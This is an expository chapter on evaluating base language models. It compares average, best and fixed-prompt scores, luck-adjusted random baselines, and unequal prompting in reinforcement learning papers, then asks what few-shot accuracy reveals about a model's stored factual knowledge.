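An evaluator who tries several prompts gets several scores, but usually publishes one number. It can be the average over the prompts, the highest score, or the score on a single prompt that everyone agreed to use beforehand. A prompt here means both the template and the demonstrations. In an invented example, two models get these scores on the same items with five different 5-shot prompts:

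| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 64 | 63 | 61 | 65 | 63 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 68 | 41 | 66 | 30 | 55 | 70 |

Model A leads by eight points on average, but B leads by five if each model gets its best prompt. If both models use prompt 1, B leads by eight points, and if both use prompt 3, A leads by 22. Any of these results could appear in a report as "5-shot accuracy".

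The average score estimates what someone would typically get by picking one of these prompts without testing it. The best score estimates performance after a search for a good prompt. The score on an agreed prompt describes performance on that prompt only, and is useful mainly because other people have run the same one.

### The average over prompts

The argument for the average depends on most users taking the first sensible prompt they write, and on the evaluator's prompts resembling theirs. Both are doubtful for a base model. Few people type casual prompts into one, and a company that builds a product around a fixed prompt will test several and keep the best. The average still reduces the effect of an unlucky prompt, but it doesn't describe any particular user's experience.

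How closely the prompts resemble ones people would write depends on who collected them. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, then removed faulty versions by hand. This left about 240 versions per task for LMentry, a set of simple word puzzles, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. They tested up to 16 instruction-tuned models on 100 items with each version. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B reached 74% with its best instruction but averaged only 17%. A user who got 17% on that task would change the prompt, so the average mostly reflects instructions that users would discard.

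Removing bad prompts after seeing the scores would be a form of prompt search. An evaluator can instead decide in advance which layouts count as ordinary, or report the median. In the invented example, B's median is 66 and A's is 63, so B leads on the median even though A leads on the average.

Mizrahi's team also tested davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, on LMentry. Its score with the benchmark's own instructions was 21 points above its estimated average over the rewritten ones. The rewrites may have been less natural, or the benchmark's makers may have settled on wording that worked well. Either way, an average over machine-written instructions can be far below the score normally reported.

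Mizrahi and colleagues call for evaluating models with several templates because model rankings often depended on the instruction. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every instruction ranks the models identically and close to 0 when the rankings have little in common. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. The BIG-bench Hard prompts included an example of the answer format, which may partly explain the higher agreement, though the tasks and the set of models also differed.

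They recommend choosing the summary to suit the purpose. They suggest the average for developers presenting a new model, and the maximum for someone who needs one prompt for one application. For a platform with many uses, they propose a combined score:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average)).

For model A this is 0.65 × 0.98 = 0.64, and for model B it is 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.60. The formula gives higher scores to models that are both good and steady, but 0.60 is not an accuracy anyone would observe by using model B. Publishing the best and the average separately gives readers more information and lets them weigh the two themselves. The choice matters less for tracking a model through pretraining, since Qian and colleagues found little difference between the mean and the maximum.

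### The best score includes some luck

One argument for reporting the best score is that a base model may fail a task it can do because the prompt is unclear, but it is unlikely to score high without the ability. The highest score should then be closest to what the model can do. But picking the maximum favors scores raised by luck, so the best score can overstate the model's ability.

Suppose ten prompts are equally good for a model, and their scores differ only because each prompt changes the answers to some borderline items. With the variance used earlier for such changes (C = 0.04), scores on 500 items have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score would be 1.4 points too high, or 3.1 points too high on 100 items. The average of the ten scores does not have this bias.

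If the prompts really differ, the best prompt will keep part of its lead on new items. The fraction it keeps is roughly the share of the variance in prompt scores that comes from real differences between prompts. The table compares the earlier worked example, in which prompts differ a lot, with the estimate for newer base models on 500 MMLU items.

| | Real standard deviation between prompts | Best of ten, above the average | Lead that persists on new items |
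|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts differ a lot | 5.0 points | 7.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Newer models on MMLU | 0.4 points | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

Searching for the best prompt is clearly worthwhile in the first case. In the second, the search mostly finds the prompt that scored highest by chance on those 500 items. The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another.

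### The best of many random guessers

Luck affects the best prompt's score most when a model performs close to chance. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, point out that evaluators often compare the best score from many prompts with the expected score of a single random guesser. They propose comparing it with the expected best score from the same number of random guessers.

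Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n items right. The probability that t independent guessers all get at most k right is F(k)ᵗ, so the probability that the best of them gets exactly k is F(k)ᵗ − F(k−1)ᵗ. Averaging over k gives the maximum random baseline:

expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σₖ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k−1)ᵗ].

Someone guessing at random on 200 four-option items gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, and has only a 0.4% chance of getting 67 or more right. Among 200 such guessers, there is a 58% chance that at least one gets 67 or more right, and the best gets 67.4 right on average, or 33.7%. So if an evaluator tried 200 prompts and reported a best score of 33%, that score would be no evidence that the model did better than guessing, even though it is well above the usual chance level of 25%.

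The table gives the baseline for other numbers of prompts and items, again with four options.

| Prompts tried | 200 items | 1,000 items | 14,042 items (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 29.8% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| 200 | 33.7% | 28.8% | 26.0% |

Yauney and Mimno applied the maximum random baseline to six models of about seven billion parameters, three of them base models, on 16 tasks with at most 200 items each. They tested one, two and four demonstrations, for a total of 288 experiments, and usually tried 200 sets of demonstrations in each. The best score beat ordinary chance in 255 experiments, but in 56 of these (22%) it did not beat the maximum random baseline. For the base models, this share fell from 26% with one demonstration to 15% with four.

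That 22% comes from a deliberately hard test. The researchers stored the models' weights in only 4 bits, and 24 of the 56 cases come from two tasks on which the models did poorly, judging logical arguments and identifying languages. When the researchers applied the baseline to Mizrahi's results for BIG-bench Hard, with ten prompts per task, only 3.3% of the apparent successes disappeared. For the search over prompt formats by Sclar and colleagues, with 320 formats and 1,000 items, 9.8% disappeared.

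The baseline can also be too strict, because it treats the guessers as independent. A model tends to give similar answers under different prompts, so 200 prompts give it fewer than 200 separate chances to be lucky. The baseline can be too lenient when some answers are correct more often than others. If A is the right answer to 40% of the items, a model that always answers A will score 40% and easily beat the baseline without knowing anything. And if a model scores 70%, beating the baseline doesn't show how much of that score came from the search.

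Readers can apply the baseline only if they know how many prompts the evaluator tried. In a sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, Yauney and Mimno found three with a statement that the reported score was the best from several prompts, and only one of those included the number of prompts.

### Finding a good prompt without extra labels

The best score also matters less to users if they can't find the prompt that produced it. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested whether someone with only five labelled examples could choose a good prompt. Their main test was LAMA, which covers 41 kinds of fact, with an average of 12 prompt wordings for each. They used nine models, from one with 82 million parameters to the largest GPT-3.

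Perez's team used two methods to choose a prompt's wording with five examples. Cross-validation puts four of the examples in the prompt and measures the probability the model gives to the answer of the fifth, then repeats this with each example as the fifth. It selects the wording that gives the right answers the highest probability. In the other method, the model predicts each answer from only the examples before it. The team averaged the results of both methods over all 120 orders of the five examples.

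Prompts chosen with either method scored barely higher than randomly chosen ones, and 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, which the researchers identified using held-out labelled data. For most of the models, cross-validation picked a better-than-average prompt only about 56% of the time. For the largest GPT-3, it picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. The researchers also tried using up to 40 labelled examples with the smaller models, but found no consistent improvement.

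The gap of 5 to 7 points probably overstates the difference slightly, because the best prompt was the one with the highest measured accuracy, which was partly due to luck. But the comparison with random choice doesn't have this problem, and it supports the paper's conclusion that earlier work had overestimated what these models could do with a few examples.

Perez and colleagues call it true few-shot learning when the few labelled examples are the only ones used for any decision, including the choice of prompt wording. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on a development set of 1,000 questions and keeps the best, the final prompt may contain only five demonstrations, but the procedure used 1,005 labelled examples, because the other 1,000 determined which prompt was chosen. They call this tuned few-shot learning and argue that the fair comparison is with a method that trains on all 1,005.

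By this standard, the original GPT-3 results were partly tuned, since Brown and colleagues used development sets to choose the number of demonstrations. The scores therefore don't show what someone with only a few labelled examples would have achieved. This matters less when comparing two base models, provided both get the same development set and the same amount of tuning.

A more recent method finds good prompts for mathematics without labels. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) searched for the best two tokens to start a base model's answer. They took 20 openings that the model was already likely to produce, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with each opening, and chose the opening whose answers to the same problem agreed most often. For Olmo 3 7B, the chosen opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings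 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

This works partly because wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ in many ways, so agreement is a good sign that an answer is right. It would probably work badly for multiple-choice questions, because a prompt that makes the model answer B every time would produce perfect agreement.

### One agreed prompt for every model

The argument for a fixed prompt is that all models take the same test and nobody can raise a score by trying more prompts. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023) gave all their models simple, deliberately untuned instructions such as "Summarize the following article:". They drew the demonstrations at random because their early experiments had shown that particular examples could suit one model and not another. OLMES also fixes the demonstrations,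 which are hand-picked.

But the same prompt can suit one model better than another. Sclar and colleagues found that changing the prompt format could reverse which of two models scored higher. In the invented example, agreeing on prompt 3 would have unintentionally hidden most of B's ability.

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports on a base model released in November 2026. Its main comparison runs every model at temperature 0 and uses five demonstrations for most benchmarks. With one demonstration, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scores 38.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A second comparison also includes LiveCodeBench but uses no demonstrations. The DeepSeek model's scores there stayed close to zero in every setting the team tried, and the team left it out of the table. The temperature also differed, so the missing demonstration may not explain the whole drop.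 But a test without demonstrations probably favours models such as Yandex's own, whose training ended with a stage of worked reasoning.

A fixed prompt can still reflect the effects of search. Its wording was often chosen while looking at the scores of older models, so it may still suit those models and their relatives. Perez and colleagues therefore advise against reusing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark. Yandex does nearly the opposite with public benchmarks. It reruns models with published results and selects a procedure that comes reasonably close to those numbers. This makes new scores comparable with old ones, but it also keeps any advantage the old procedure gave.

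### Unequal effort in reinforcement learning papers

Comparisons are least reliable when only one model gets a well-chosen prompt. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that this had happened in several widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt problems and trains it to produce more of the answers that earn a reward. Most of the seven papers they checked reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developer or a standardized evaluation had. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in those other tests.

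They suggest possible causes, including unsuitable prompt formats, software that missed correct answers, poor temperature settings and limits on output length. Few-shot prompting could have fixed some of the formatting problems without any training. They therefore argue that a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat a few-shot prompt.

One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. The starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert, Prabhu and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. From that baseline, the gain with random rewards would have been only about six points.

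But that calculation mixes two evaluations. A better prompt might have raised the trained model's score as well, and the gain could still be large. Settling this requires testing the model with the same prompts and the same effort before and after training. Hochlehnert's team did this for three other versions of the model that developers had trained with reinforcement learning. Those versions scored 76.5, 76.9 and 79.4, so training added 12 to 15 points, about half of the 29.1 points that Shao's team reported for correct rewards. The training methods differed, so unequal prompting may not explain the whole difference.

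Even the standardized evaluation may have been unfair to some base models, because it used no demonstrations. In the same tests, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 1.5B base model scored 3.3% on MATH-500 and its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. Much of that gap is probably because the base model didn't answer in the expected form.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team to their Spurious Rewards work, reports that their results held across several prompts. The team also searched for better prompts and found that meaningless placeholder text, of the kind designers use to fill a page, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without further training. The placeholder text beat all the standard prompts they tried. This gain is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards, which makes it hard to interpret either as new ability. Shao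 and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability, and say that random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, describes several possible explanations, including that a side effect of the training algorithm strengthens the model's existing tendencies and that the model had already seen the test problems. The studies used different prompts and different models, which makes their results harder to reconcile.

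Wang and colleagues provide the clearest test of equal effort. The two-token opening raised the untrained Olmo 3 7B from 42% to 78% on MATH-500, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75% without it. For Qwen3 14B, the opening raised the score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version. The researchers also trained both models with the opening in place, so that they had the same help before and after training, and 300 steps of reinforcement learning then added little.

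## What a few-shot score says about knowledge

A model can miss a question about a fact it picked up in pretraining, or answer correctly without knowing the fact. A score of 60% on a geography benchmark therefore doesn't show that the model knows 60% of the facts in it, though a reader will probably conclude that it does. Averaging over trials makes the score more precise, but the score still isn't a count of known facts.

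### What a wrong answer can mean

Suppose a base model answers "Mombasa" when the prompt asks for the capital of Kenya. The model may not have learned the fact, because its pretraining text rarely or never described Nairobi as a capital. It may have learned the fact but failed to recall it with this prompt, perhaps because a demonstration about a port made Mombasa more probable. Or it may not have followed the format and instead started a list of Kenyan cities, from which the scoring software took the first name. The answer scores zero in all three cases. More pretraining text about East Africa would supply a missing fact, but a better prompt might fix a failure of recall or format.

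Format failures are the easiest to find, because changing the prompt or scoring program can remove them. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) counted a GSM8K problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. A three-billion-parameter Llama base model solved 56.7% of the problems without demonstrations and 73.9% with eight. As with GPT-3 on WebQuestions, the score without demonstrations understated what the model could do. For Qwen3 8B, though, the demonstrations lowered the score from 97.7% to 93.0%.

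The Qwen3 14B base model scored 10.8 points higher than its instruction-tuned version on MATH-500 when one program marked the answers, but only 0.8 points higher when another program marked them. Most of the 10.8-point lead came from how the first program read the answers.

It is harder to tell an absent fact from one the model fails to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to do so with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to where the answer appears and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They sampled eight responses to each task and counted the fact as "encoded" if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were right.

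To count as "knowing" the fact, the model had to pass four questions without the article, by the same majority rule. Two of these asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Across the 13 models tested, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The strongest models had encoded obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

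Some of this difference comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and the results are independent. It would then encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66% (0.9⁴), even though the article made no difference. Pass rates of 95% for popular facts and 85% for obscure ones would give a gap of two points in encoding and 29 in knowledge. Real results aren't independent, so the definitions probably don't explain the whole difference. The gains from reasoning are better evidence that models often have facts they don't recall directly, although a model can sometimes work out an answer from other facts.

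GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are also trained to answer requests, so the percentages may not apply to base models. But completing an article is a natural test for a base model, since it resembles pretraining and needs no demonstrations.

### Right answers without the fact

If a model knows a share k of the answers to a four-option test and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 60% would then mean it knows about 47% of the answers.

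That correction is too small if the model can rule out some options. In the Kenya question, a model that has learned only that Kampala is in Uganda and Dodoma is in Tanzania can eliminate both and guess between Mombasa and Nairobi. It will be right half the time without having learned Kenya's capital.

The options can also contain cues to the right answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined WMDP-Bio, a four-option biology test with 1,273 questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three language models that saw the options but not the questions scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on 405 questions. If they had guessed randomly and independently, all three would have been right on about 20. These 405 questions aren't necessarily faulty, because if only one option is a true statement, a model that knows the biology can pick it out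 without seeing the question.

Multiple choice can also give credit for a fact that the model recognises but can't produce. Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at writing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but no worse at choosing the right answers from a list. Whether recognition should count as knowledge depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants the model to write accurate text, for example, needs it to produce the fact.

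A model can still guess when it writes its own answer, even though it has no options to eliminate. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) credits the researcher Owain Evans with an extreme example. If a question asks for any composite number up to 100, a model that picks a number in that range at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

### A measure for single facts

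Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, needed to find out which facts a base model had already learned before they fine-tuned it. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 with questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, capitals and record labels.

They asked each question with ten different 4-shot prompts, using random demonstrations of the same kind of fact. A question about one person's birthplace, for example, followed four solved questions about other people's. From each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per fact. They then put each fact into one of four classes:

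- HighlyKnown: all ten greedy answers are right.
- MaybeKnown: some of the greedy answers are right, but not all.
- WeaklyKnown: no greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is right.

The table classifies four capitals using invented results.

| Question and answer | Greedy answers right, of 10 | Sampled answers right, of 160 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
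| Kenya: Nairobi | 10 | 159 | HighlyKnown |
| Burkina Faso: Ouagadougou | 6 | 90 | MaybeKnown |
| Palau: Ngerulmud | 0 | 5 | WeaklyKnown |
| Turkana County: Lodwar | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

A 4-shot test with a single prompt would mark Nairobi right, Ngerulmud and Lodwar wrong, and Ouagadougou right or wrong depending on the demonstrations.

Which class a fact falls into depends partly on luck. If the greedy answer is right for 95% of possible prompts, it has a 60% chance of being right for all ten prompts used. If the correct answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each independent sample, it has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 160 samples, and one appearance is enough to keep the fact out of the Unknown class.

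This matters most for questions with few plausible answers. Only 5% of questions about which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of questions about where someone was born. Countries are probably easier to learn, but also easier to guess. For questions about which country something was created in, 71% of the facts were HighlyKnown. A model that always answered "United States" would get every American item right with all ten prompts, so the measure would class those facts as HighlyKnown.

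### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 facts. Model A always recalls 600 of them and never the other 400. Model B always recalls 200 and recalls each of the other 800 with half of the possible prompts. Both have an expected accuracy of 60%, and averaging over more trials only brings both scores closer to 60%.

The variation between trials doesn't show the difference very clearly either, because model B's score has a standard deviation of only 1.4 points if the 800 uncertain facts vary independently. But a better prompt or a little fine-tuning might raise model B's score a lot, while model A would have to learn new facts to improve.

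An evaluator can see the difference by counting how often each item was right. Over ten greedy trials with different demonstrations, model A gets each item right either every time or never, while model B gets most of its 800 uncertain items right between three and seven times. Anyone who runs such trials can compute the first half of Gekhman's measure by saving the result for each item. A published mean and standard deviation don't include these counts.

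The gap can be large. Of the 81,700 training questions that Gekhman and colleagues classified, 24% were HighlyKnown and 25% were MaybeKnown. A greedy run with any one of their prompts would therefore have scored between 24% and 49%, yet the model produced the right answer at least once for 66% of the questions.

### Testing the classes

No one has a list of what a model knows, so Gekhman's team tested the classes indirectly. They fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions in the natural mix of classes, then tested it on separate questions they had already classified. If the model really lacked an Unknown fact, fine-tuning on other questions shouldn't make it answer correctly. The table gives test accuracy when the model did best on a development set and after 50 passes through the training questions.

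| Class before fine-tuning | Accuracy at the best point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| MaybeKnown | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| WeaklyKnown | 14.1% | 14.8% |
| Unknown | 1.8% | 2.5% |

The classes predicted the results well. With fewer than ten prompts, the fine-tuned model got more of the facts classed as Unknown right. The researchers also tried showing the model the correct answer and asking whether it was true. When they used this method to label the same share of facts as Unknown, the fine-tuned model got many more of them right.

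However, the tests before and after fine-tuning used much the same kind of question, so the model could fail both on a fact that it could produce only when completing the original article. Scoring also required an exact match with the reference answer. When the researchers checked 100 answers marked wrong, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases and four were either more specific or less specific than the reference. "Unknown" therefore means that the model never gave the expected answer to this kind of question, which is good but not conclusive evidence that the fact is absent.

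*MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) applied the same measure to newer base models. The table compares two of them with PaLM 2 on the 81,700 training questions.

| Class | PaLM 2 | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 23.9% | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| WeaklyKnown | 16.9% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| Unknown | 33.9% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

In all three models, 39% to 42% of the facts were MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown, so a single greedy test would often have misrepresented how well the model knew them.

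To study what happens when fine-tuning makes a model lose facts, the researchers then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B only on facts it already knew and another only on Unknown facts. On separate questions, the first copy scored 33.3% and the second 17.8%. To test whether the second copy had really lost the answers it missed, they added a fixed vector to its activations halfway through the network. The best vector raised its score to 23.8%, and the first copy had correctly answered 78% of the questions the second recovered.

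Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that part of the loss came from disrupted access to facts that the model still held. This is plausible, and similar gains on separate test questions make it unlikely that the vector they picked worked only by chance. But many of the recovered answers were countries, and a vector could recover some of those by making common country names more probable, without restoring access to particular facts. Even the best vector recovered less than half of the lost points, and the experiment doesn't explain the rest of the loss.

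### One prompt and thirty samples

Kadavath and colleagues also measured knowledge one question at a time, but they used a single 10-shot prompt for each TriviaQA question. They sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 1 and measured the fraction that were right. They used ten demonstrations so that the model would almost always follow the format, because their software compared the model's answers with the accepted ones as text.

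At that temperature, the fraction estimates the probability the model gives to a correct answer after that prompt. It can't show whether other demonstrations would have changed the answer. Gekhman uses ten prompts to test that.

The two methods can also rank facts differently. Suppose the possible answers are single tokens, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.55 with every prompt. Greedy decoding always picks it, so Gekhman's team would call the fact HighlyKnown, while Kadavath's measure would be about 0.55. If another fact's right answer has a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one has 0.5, that fact is only WeaklyKnown, but Kadavath's measure is still about 0.45. With 30 samples, the fraction of correct answers has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so Kadavath's measure would often fail to separate the two facts.

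Kadavath's team wanted to train models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and one prompt per question suits that purpose. Gekhman's method is better for deciding whether a model lacks a fact, because an unlucky set of demonstrations is less likely to determine the result.

Kadavath and colleagues also compared two 12-billion-parameter models of roughly equal ability, pretrained on different data. One answered 650 TriviaQA test questions that the other missed, and missed 826 that the other answered. The models presumably learned some different facts. But two runs of the same model would also disagree half the time on a fact that each run had an independent 50% chance of recalling. Some of the 1,476 differences may therefore reflect unstable recall.

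### A model that never read the text

An evaluator usually can't check whether a low score means that the model lacks the facts, because nobody knows exactly what it learned from its pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that they had good reason to expect would lack certain facts. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them removed text about biology that could help someone make biological weapons. A strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, which was 8–9% of the documents. A weaker version used a second program in the last stage of training to keep some of the harmless documents. A comparison model had no filter.

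They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which covers related but less dangerous knowledge. To limit the effect of shortcuts, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered from the options alone and scored the remaining 868. They also used a cloze test of 1,076 questions, leaving out those that don't make sense without the options. Chance is 25% in every column.

| Model | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 | Cloze |
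|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The filtered models' cloze scores are indistinguishable from chance, so the first column alone could lead a reader to overestimate how much of the subject they still knew. Even their 34–35% on the 868 questions may reflect little knowledge of the removed material, because the published figures imply that the models that saw only the options would score between 27% and 34% on them. The filtered models may therefore be using cues that remain in the options, perhaps with some help from general biology or from documents that the filter missed.

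A cloze score near chance wouldn't prove much by itself, since even Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 72.4% on all the questions, reached only 46.3% in cloze form. The comparison with the unfiltered model is more convincing because that model had the same architecture, amount of training and tests. The filtered models hadn't simply become worse at taking tests, since they did about as well on other subjects, scoring 43.2% and 44.8% on MMLU compared with the unfiltered model's 44.9%.

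O'Brien's team also tried to draw out hidden knowledge by putting 16 solved questions in the prompt, but the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They could understand the questions and use the information, so a failure to follow the format can't explain why they scored low without the passage.

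As another check, the researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text with no special biology content. They had first applied circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject after pretraining, to the unfiltered model. The fine-tuning quickly undid its effect. That text would hardly have taught the model the biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the biology tests.

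The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filters had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods such as circuit breaking. This supports the view that the facts were absent. Gains from such training are harder to interpret, because a model that improves after training on the relevant text may have recovered an old fact or learned a new one. Improvement after training on unrelated text is much better evidence that the model already had the fact.

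Few evaluators have an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data to compare with the one they are testing. Without that comparison, a low score is reasonable evidence that the model lacks the knowledge only if it does well on other subjects in the same format and still fails with different prompts and with sampled answers.

### Practice with the test format

Practice with text laid out like the test can also raise a score without adding any knowledge. Suppose two models each know 60% of the answers to a four-option test and guess on the rest. The first always gives the letter of the option it prefers, so its expected score is 70%. The second can't connect its preferred option to a letter on 30% of the items and picks a letter at random on those. Its expected score is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 25% = 56.5%, which is 13.5 points lower even though it knows as many answers as the first.

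The random-label experiments suggest that demonstrations mainly convey format and topic, so they should reduce this kind of gap. But five examples can't replace pretraining on millions of solved questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argued in 2024 that familiarity with the test format explains much of the difference in performance between models. To correct for this, they fine-tune every model on the same practice questions before comparing them.

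O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their filter had also removed useful practice with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after removing any that the biology filter caught. On the 868 biology questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed just under ten points, so a lack of practice almost certainly didn't cause it.

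Both models had already had plenty of practice before the fine-tuning, because the last 50 billion tokens of their training included 8.4 billion from Flan, a collection of solved tasks with many multiple-choice questions. The small gains therefore don't show that practice is unimportant in general, and the same fine-tuning might change the scores of less prepared models much more. It used about 36 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the pretraining, so a developer comparing two base models could easily run it.

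Practice can also affect scores on benchmarks that look quite different from the practice questions. After the same fine-tuning, the unfiltered model's score on LAMBADA, where the model must supply a passage's last word, rose from 51.9% to 61.6%, while its MMLU score fell by two points. The extra questions probably changed how the model responds to a prompt more than they added to its knowledge.

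The clearest sign that a score can rise without new knowledge comes from an experiment by O'Brien's team. They used a language model to rewrite biology papers to include false information, then added the rewritten papers to the filtered model's training data. The team expected the model's biology scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. They tentatively suggest that the false papers made the model more familiar with biological terms, which helped it use cues in the answer options.

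Later results for instruction-tuned models also suggest that benchmark skill doesn't always transfer. Munjal and colleagues tested Kimi K2 on MATH-500 and on similar problems altered so that familiar solution methods no longer work. The model solved 94.2% of the original problems and 76.3% of the altered ones. The altered problems may be harder, so the difference doesn't directly measure how much practice helped. Fresh questions of equal difficulty would be a better test, because a model that has only learned the benchmark's usual patterns should do worse on them.
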